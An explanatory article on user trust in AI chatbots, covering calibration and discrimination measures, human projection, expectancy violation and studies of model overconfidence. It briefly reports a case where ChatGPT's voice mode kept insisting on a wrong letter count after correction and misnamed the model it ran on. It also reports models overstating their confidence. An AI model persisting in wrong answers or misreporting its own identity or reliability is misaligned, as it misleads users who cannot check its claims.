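# Loss of User Trust When an AI Model Sounds More Capable Than It Is

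## How trust in an AI system is defined and measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can write fluently about almost anything, even when what they write is false. Users who cannot check an answer tend to judge the system by how it talks, how its maker advertises it, and what they have already seen it do. The ability they infer from these signs is the system's apparent capability, which can be much greater than its actual capability. If an error then reveals the difference, users may trust the system less, though they may keep using it.

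In September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, and still answered three through several rounds of correction. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the assistant had just said it ran on GPT-6 and described that model as "pretty much" the smartest one available. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to stronger models but had not done so in this case.

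Someone who could not count the letters in a short word would probably be bad at much else. Researchers call it human projection when users apply the same inference to software. A user who does so after a confidently wrong answer like this one will distrust the system on far more than letter-counting. But a clip like Husk's spreads because the error is absurd, so it is a poor sample of how the system does on ordinary questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from such errors. Its opening example is a chatbot that recommends walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which leaves the car at home. The researchers write that they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often the failures occur in everyday use.

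The tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has is called the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA mostly turned users' statements back into questions, but some users were convinced that it understood them.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that an AI system will perform well on a task. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer, delegating a job or returning to the product. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which later work on chatbots often draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine,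 and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. Belief and trust are distinct in this account, but a study that asks chatbot users for a rating or a probability can hardly separate them, so treating trust as a belief does little harm.

Trust should be measured separately from reliance, because people may follow advice from a system they rate as unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed two-option reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students learned after each conversation that it had been wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the fifth question, which they felt unsure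 about. Since each question had only two options, they could have benefited from the chatbot's consistent errors by choosing the opposite answer, but most did not.

A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave a more ordinary reason for the same split. The student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

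*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust ratings and their reliance on the AI, meaning their tendency to follow its advice. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in reliance. Even this figure is uncertain, because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the groups that saw different explanations.

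### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Lee and See graph a user's trust against a system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust is the area above the diagonal, and it leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They call the area below the diagonal distrust, which leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer the word "undertrust" for chatbots because it draws attention to the opportunities that an overcautious user misses.

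Trust needs to be more than right on average, and Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a very good system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the product as a whole. Husk's clip shows the trouble with specificity. A viewer who thought less of GPT-6 after watching it blamed the wrong model, though it is hard to see how the viewer could have known better, because the assistant itself had named GPT-6.

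The trust people report can depend on the stakes. One respondent in a survey by Ryser and colleagues reported trusting ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this cannot be calibrated trust, because the chatbot does not become more accurate when less depends on it. The respondent probably adjusts reliance rather than trust, sensibly requiring more certainty before acting on an answer that matters.

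### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 answers right, and its first answer is wrong. One user accepts every answer. A second user accepts the first answer, discovers the error and rejects the other 99. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion if the user would have forgiven a human adviser for the same mistake. A third user is selective, accepting 60 of the 70 right answers and 8 of the 30 wrong ones. A user who rejects an answer relies on their own judgment, which is right half the time.

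| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Rejects everything after one error | 0 | 1 | 70 | 29 | about 50 |
| Selective | 60 | 8 | 10 | 22 | 76 |

If this user stops using the system after one error, they lose about 20 correct answers. Stopping would be better than accepting every answer only if the user's own judgment were right more than about 71% of the time, so whether they should stop after an error depends partly on what else they can rely on. If their own judgment were right less than about 31% of the time, accepting every answer would be better even than accepting answers selectively.

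Accepting every answer is weak evidence of overtrust, because the table doesn't show what users believe. A user who accepts everything may think the assistant is infallible, which is overtrust, or may correctly believe that it is right 70% of the time and accept every answer because the alternative is a coin flip. The selective user differs in discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. A person can have perfectly calibrated trust without any of this ability.

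### Calibration and discrimination in numbers

The same two ideas apply to the model itself. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) takes over from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. One sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

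$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that got nine out of ten right at 60% confidence, and was otherwise calibrated, could also score 0.15.

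Discrimination needs a different measure, most commonly the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means the confidence scores separate right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 24 pairs, lower confidence in 24, and the same confidence in 48. The AUC is (24 + 48/2)/96 = 0.5, so the model's confidence scores of 90% and 60% give no information about which answers are right.

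Improving a model's calibration does not necessarily improve its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the case of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because every answer gets the same score. A model can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. If it gave 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one, its AUC would be 1, but a listener would hear it as confident every time.

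Yona and colleagues find that published AUC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model with an AUC of 0.71 that errs on a quarter of its answers, reducing the error rate to 5% requires withholding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, the figure is still about 28%. Users who want to accept only correct answers face the same tradeoff, usually with a worse signal, because most chatbots do not display a confidence score.

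Researchers can measure users' trust by putting the users' own estimates into the same formulas. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the paper's illustration of the method, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95. Users can therefore overtrust a model whose internal confidence is well calibrated if its wording conveys none of the uncertainty. They can also have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model if they have learned from experience that it is right about 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

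### What studies record as trust

ECE and AUC require a probability for every answer, which people rarely volunteer. Most research therefore uses data that are easier to collect, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they collected different data.

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate it on a scale, often from 1 to 7. A rating measures the attitude directly, but researchers cannot check whether it is too high or too low, because no level of accuracy corresponds to a 5. It may also reflect something other than the system's performance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that users can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

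Having participants bet money on whether the next answer will be right avoids the scale problem, because the stakes can yield an estimate to compare with the system's accuracy. Participants also have a reason to answer carefully, since they can lose money. But a cautious person may bet little even on a system they trust. Willingness to pay measures trust even less precisely. People also pay for speed and convenience, and someone who trusts a chatbot completely may refuse to pay because a free one is good enough.

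The standard measure of reliance is agreement with advice. The simplest version counts how often users end up with the AI's answer, but it doesn't show whether they accept the right answers. In the worked example, the selective user accepts 68 answers, 60 of them right. Someone who accepted 68 at random would have the same agreement rate with only about 48 right. Agreement also counts cases in which the user would have given that answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that deal with this by recording the user's answer before the advice arrives. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. These measures are clearly better, but they need a first answer, and people often turn to a chatbot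 because they do not have one. The evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments in the review relied on novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have used the number of AI predictions a user follows to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ. A headline about "trust" may therefore be based only on users' behaviour.

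Outside the laboratory, researchers and companies mostly have records of use. Conversation logs show what users typed next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of such logs, cautions that they reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. Return visits are an even weaker measure of trust, because people also come back out of habit, because an employer pays for the subscription, or because nobody else is available to help. A user who no longer trusts a chatbot and checks every answer elsewhere may log in as often as one who never checks.

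## What a user infers from an error, in theory

One wrong answer is weak evidence about a chatbot's average accuracy. But if the error is a kind that only a poor system would make, it can be good reason to think much less of the chatbot. Whether a sudden loss of trust is reasonable therefore depends on whether users can recognize such errors.

### The ability model

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) begins with how people judge one another. In the paper's ability model, an observer watches someone succeed or fail at tasks in one field, such as mathematics. The observer assumes that the person has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a known difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests make much the same assumptions when they estimate pupils' proficiency.

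The model also needs an assumption about how much each result reveals. For an ability θ′ greater than θ and a difficulty δ′ greater than δ:

$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}$$

The left-hand condition makes success on a hard task better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, because few weak performers manage it. The right-hand condition makes failure on an easy task better evidence of low ability, because strong performers hardly ever fail there. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints the right-hand inequality the other way round, but its predictions, and the logistic curves that test designers use, require this direction.)

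Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a chatbot is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak. Strong systems fail 1% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while weak systems fail 20% and 80%. The user then sees the chatbot fail an easy task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is strong becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.008}{0.048} \approx 17\%$$

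If the chatbot had failed a hard task instead, the figure would be 0.24/0.40, or 60%. The easy failure also lowers the share of hard tasks the user expects the chatbot to get right, from 60% to 28%. If the invented failure rates were true, the user's reasoning would be correct.

### Human projection

The failure rates are the weak point, because the user has taken "easy" and "hard" from experience with people. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a user perceives for an AI as a mixture of human difficulty and the AI's real difficulty:

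$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

The weight λ is the degree of human projection. At 0 the user sees what is actually hard for the AI, and at 1 they assume that the same things are hard for the AI as for people. The economists derive this formula by assuming that the user has only a vague impression of what is hard for an AI and fills in the rest from what they know about people. Some projection is therefore reasonable for someone who knows little about the technology.

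Now suppose that the AI's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task. Strong systems fail 15.5% of both easy and hard tasks, and weak systems fail 50% of both, which keeps overall reliability the same on an even mix of the two. A failure on an easy task is then exactly as informative as a failure on a hard one. The table shows how one observation changes the probability that the chatbot is strong, which starts at 80%.

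| The user sees | Belief of a user who projects | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 17% | 55% |
| Failure on a hard task | 60% | 55% |
| Success on an easy task | 83% | 87% |
| Success on a hard task | 93% | 87% |

After the chatbot fails an easy task, the user who projects expects it to succeed on 28% of hard tasks, when the right estimate is 69%. The same habit causes overtrust after a success. A user who has just watched the chatbot solve a hard problem expects it to get 98% of easy tasks right, when the right estimate is 80%, and may well stop checking them.

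*Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, describes how people who see a robot perform an advanced skill assume that it also has the basic skills a human would need for it. This can be wrong. A robot that can tutor a child, for example, may be unable to recognise that the child is choking. In an interview with Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers could weight errors in training by how much each damages users' trust, instead of maximising the share of good answers. That would probably retain more users, but it could also hide the signs that help users recognise a weak system.

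### Whether AI errors follow human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, while adults they recruited online got 67%. Its success rate did not correlate with how hard people found the problems, and it failed roughly a fifth of them at every level of difficulty.

That model is long out of date, but newer models show the same mismatch. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares people with 18 models and finds a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that a model's failure on a question people find easy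 deserves less weight than its failure on one they find hard. But people got between 76% and 84% right in the categories reported, so the questions varied little in how hard people found them.

Factual questions can show the same mismatch. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". Systems built on language models got over 90% of the questions right in a quiz competition of this kind. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds that disagreement between human graders does not reliably predict where language models grade short school answers badly.

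*Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025), however, reports that models handling both images and text generally became less accurate as questions became harder for people. GPT-4V, a strong model at the time, still failed some easy questions and correctly answered some that all three crowd workers who tried them had got wrong. A failure on an easy question therefore deserves extra weight on some tasks but not on others, and an ordinary user can hardly know which.

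### All-or-nothing adoption

Projection can also distort decisions about which tasks to give an AI. In another invented example, a firm has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its staff get 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones right, while an AI gets 70% of each right. The firm would do best to use the AI only for the hard tasks.

Suppose a firm's staff get 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks right, while an AI gets 70% of each right. The firm would do best to give the easy tasks to its staff and the hard ones to the AI, but it cannot settle on this split if it assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for the AI. It sees the AI beat its staff on hard tasks and concludes that the AI has more ability. With a logistic curve for the probability of success, it then expects the AI to get about 98% of easy tasks right, so it hands those over too. The AI does worse than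 expected on them, but the firm still tries to explain both results with a single level of ability. On the logistic curve, the best-fitting level is above the staff's whenever the AI's two success rates add up to more than theirs. Since 70 + 70 is more than 90 + 30, the firm keeps the AI on everything. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it gets 140 of every 200 right instead of the 160 it would get by splitting them.

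If the AI got 55% of each kind of task right, its total would be 110, below the staff's 120. The firm would judge the AI less able than its staff and stop using it entirely, although the AI is nearly twice as good as they are at hard tasks. The firm would then see no more of the AI's results, so it would have no new evidence to change its mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove the general result for full projection, λ = 1, using Berk-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the user makes the best choice given their belief, and that belief is the one that best fits the results of the choice. Using the AI for nothing is always an equilibrium, and using it for only one of the two kinds of task never is. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if the AI's pair of success rates lies above a downward-sloping line through the pair for humans. In an extension where the technology improves over time,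 users adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

The theorem assumes that no amount of evidence reduces projection, which is too strong for many users. The student who called AI "terrible at math" had evidently judged math separately from other subjects. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments support the idea that people tend to project, but not every participant adopted AI for either all tasks or none.

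### From one answer to other tasks

The ability model applies within a field, but it does not specify where users think a field ends. To collect data on this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. The human generalisation function is their name for the rule people use to revise the estimate after seeing the response. Their 18,972 examples cover 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to law.

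For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to produce a change. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict from the two questions and the first result whether a person would revise their estimate. Its AUC was 0.81, against 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. People evidently generalise in a fairly predictable way.

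People seem to learn more from errors than from successes. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted, on average, a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT learned from data that the researchers had steered towards revisions, but the difference fits the ability model. One of the paper's examples also fits the model. A right answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to affect what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

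A more capable model can perform worse in practice if users generalise wrongly from what they see. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, including questions it gets wrong. The user of the first model asks it only for arithmetic and gets no errors.

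To test real models, the researchers scored how well predicted human beliefs matched each model's answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the predicted belief that it is right, the score before rescaling is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger α gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief that it will answer correctly reaches α/(1+α), so α is 1 for a 50% threshold and 99 for a 99% threshold. GPT-4 scored best of eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569 against 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca, but worst at the 99% threshold, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. This is probably because a better model answers more of the observed questions correctly, which raises people's belief in its answers to other questions, including those it gets wrong.

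The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only one or two percentage points of belief. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to score lower, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the beliefs came from BERT, and the survey did not name the model, so GPT-4's reputation played no part. The models were also from the 2023 generation and far weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model makes fewer errors, but a user may be less prepared for each one because it follows a longer run of right answers.

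*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) suggests why better models could keep surprising people. It treats tasks as points on a line. The AI model has correct answers at scattered points and must interpolate between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak areas more often than a simple average over gaps suggests. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the long ones still make up 80% of the crossing.

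The theoretical model also implies a different response to an error. It treats gaps in the AI's knowledge as independent of one another, so a user who already knows how dense that knowledge is should lower their trust only for tasks in the same gap as the error. But users cannot see where the gap ends, and two questions that look alike to them may be far apart for the AI.

### Expectation violation

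Human projection is a theory of what users conclude about ability. Expectancy violations theory, from research on human communication, is about how people react when someone behaves unexpectedly. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that considers both whether an outcome was expected and whether it was good or bad. An unexpected bad outcome is a negative violation, and should do more damage than a bad outcome the user expected.

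Both theories predict that users lose more trust after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. In the worked example, the user expected the chatbot to fail an easy task about 5% of the time and a hard task 40% of the time, so the easy failure is also more surprising. An experiment that only compares errors on easy and hard tasks therefore cannot distinguish between the two theories.

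The ability model and expectation violation make opposite predictions about prior boasting. Suppose an advertisement raises the user's belief that the chatbot is strong from 80% to 95%. In the ability model, the same failure on an easy task now lowers that belief to 49%, rather than to 17%. If the failure makes the user disregard the advertisement, the belief falls to 17%, as if they had never seen it. It would fall further only if the user took a false boast as a sign of a bad product. Expectation violation predicts that the boast lowers trust after a failure, because it widens the gap between what the user expected and what they got.

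Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested two theories of how expectations affect users' ratings. Assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so advance praise should raise ratings. Contrast theory holds that people judge the difference between expectation and experience. Participants read a label such as "toddler" or "trained professional", then planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. A hidden person who did not know the label wrote the replies. Participants' intention to adopt the system averaged 4.25 after low-competence labels and 3.42 after high-competence ones, which supports contrast theory.

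A follow-up with five labels makes the effect of boasting look weaker. Only "toddler" produced a clear benefit, and intention to adopt did not differ significantly among the other four, which ranged from "middle schooler" to "trained professional". Modest advertising may therefore help a company little unless it is extremely modest. It would also lose the company customers, since people who had only read the labels were much more eager to try the systems that sounded competent. Unlike labels that suggested competence, those that suggested warmth made people more willing to cooperate after use, as assimilation theory predicts.

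The study did not vary whether the system made errors. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* (Rheu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) varied both a social support chatbot's label and the quality of its replies. When the replies were generic, people rated the chatbot worse if it was labelled an expert. Replies that responded to what the person had written improved ratings regardless of the label. This suggests that claiming expertise does harm mainly when the performance is poor. *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions* (Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney, 2021) also found, with 175 participants, that prior expectations affected ratings beyond the effect of the chatbot's actual performance.

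Lew and Walther (2023) found less support for expectancy violations theory than for the idea that people apply the ordinary rules of conversation to humans and chatbots alike. In an online shopping chat, fast, relevant replies made both seem credible.

The order of errors is another way to test the theories, because under Bayes' rule two errors lead to the same final belief in either order. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robots, reports that a severe failure hurt trust more when it followed a mild one, and attributes this to surprise. This result alone does not decide between the theories, because the ability model also allows a larger fall after a mild error, when trust is still higher.

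### The belief in perfect machines

Research on automation offers a third explanation, the perfect automation schema, or the belief that machines do not make mistakes. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* gives the usual argument that people expect nearly perfect performance from a machine but not from a colleague, so trust falls more steeply after a machine's error. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the idea to the high trust that many users placed in ChatGPT before they learned that it invents sources.

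In its pure form, the belief is that a perfect machine never fails, so any failure proves that this machine is not perfect, however easy or hard the task. Unlike human projection, this account also predicts that users will lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a scale that divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs, which hold that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Only all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors. A boast that only raises expectations may therefore do little harm to users who do not hold all-or-none beliefs. The finding also fits poorly with expectation violation, which gives high expectations a central role.

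Perhaps few chatbot users believe that AI is perfect. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of success on every problem. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, that people trust an AI less than a human expert from the start and that trust in both falls and recovers in the same way.

| Account | Easy error | Hard error | Effect of a boast the user believed |
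|---|---|---|---|
| Human projection | Large loss of trust, also on harder tasks | Small loss | Trust after the error is higher than without the boast, or the same |
| Expectation violation | Large loss, because the error is unexpected | Small loss, unless the boast promised success on hard tasks | Trust after the error is lower than without the boast |
| Belief in perfect machines | Large loss | Equally large loss | Steeper fall if the boast strengthened the belief in perfection |

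A study testing the predictions about boasting has to compare the level of trust after the error, not only the size of the fall. In the ability model, failing an easy task lowers a user's trust from 50% to 5%, from 80% to 17%, or from 95% to 49%. These are falls of 45, 63 and 46 points, so a boast that raises initial trust can make the fall larger or smaller, but it always leaves the user with more trust after the error than no boast would.

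## How sure models sound and how often they are right

Chatbots and people both tend to overestimate how often they are right. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with paid online participants on the same five tasks. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches showed in a game like Pictionary, and answered two sets of trivia questions that were hard or impossible to look up. The tests ran between late 2023 and March 2025 and used the best free version of each chatbot at the time.

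In the sketching game and the trivia, everyone estimated their score twice, first after a short practice round that revealed the answers and again after the main round. The main round did not reveal the answers, so any improvement in the second estimate had to come from doing the task. The table gives the averages for the sketches and the first trivia set.

| Task | Participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
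|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
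| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch out of 20 on average, then estimated that it had recognised 14. Bittel's press release for the university, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Cash comparing Gemini to a friend who boasts about playing pool but never makes a shot.

The paper's claims are milder than the press release's. Its main measure is the distance between a participant's estimate and their actual score. The chatbots' estimates were closer than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as close in four and further off in seven. Gemini's result is also an extreme case, because interpreting images was a fairly new ability for chatbots in mid-2024. People did not always learn from experience either. After the trivia, they thought they had got 9.7 of 22 right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

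Still, a person who had failed at 19 sketches out of 20 would probably sound less sure by the end. Oppenheimer says in the press release that listeners take a furrowed brow or a slow reply as a sign of doubt, and that a chatbot gives them few such signs.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state the probability that their answers were correct. The stated probabilities averaged 88%, and the models were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

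Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one in which only difficulty varies. They told a model a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death. The model also estimated the probability that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

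The models' confidence fell too little as the questions got harder. For Claude Haiku 3, each extra percentage point of difficulty added 0.996 points of overconfidence, about what would happen if its accuracy fell and its stated confidence stayed the same. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and only 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models also had a much lower expected calibration error than the chat models (0.037 against 0.150). People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. This pattern is awkward for users because the hard questions are often the ones they cannot check themselves.

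Some newer models do considerably better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some of the leading ones from early 2026. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

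Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question, though one volunteer's score is weak evidence about people in general.

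A model can answer most questions correctly and still score worse than a random guesser on this measure. If it gets 60% of the questions right and states 95% confidence every time, its score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36. The worst model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was one of Google's newest models at the time, but a small one, and within each family the larger models scored better. Users of free or cheap services often get the smaller models.

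A very capable model can also be badly overconfident if the questions are hard enough. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chances was 62%. It settled nine of the 87, or 10%, in about three weeks.

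The model settled nine open conjectures in three weeks, which is impressive, but its forecast was too high by a factor of six. Stating 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.351). According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction of the problem for a full proof. Part of the gap probably comes from how they built the list, because a model that picks problems by its own estimate of success will pick many for which that estimate is too high.

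The model's estimates were useful for ranking the problems. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

### What a stated confidence is worth to a user

Most people want to know whether to believe a particular answer, which requires discrimination rather than calibration. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports how GPT-4o and three other systems did on 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more, the study's threshold for high confidence, on 232 of them. It got 71% of those right, compared with 70% of all the questions, so a high score was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

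GPT-4o's low confidence was more useful, since four of the five answers it gave with less confidence were wrong. Across the four systems, 18 of 28 such answers were wrong. In the press release, Cash advises users to ask a chatbot how confident it is and to distrust the answer if the confidence is low. The exam results support this advice, but a user who followed it would have caught only 8% of the errors.

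On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't help users judge whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying a teenage author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so the number mainly reflected which model someone had asked. In ConfidenceBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more confident on its right answers than on its wrong ones. A user can't easily tell which of these cases applies to their question.

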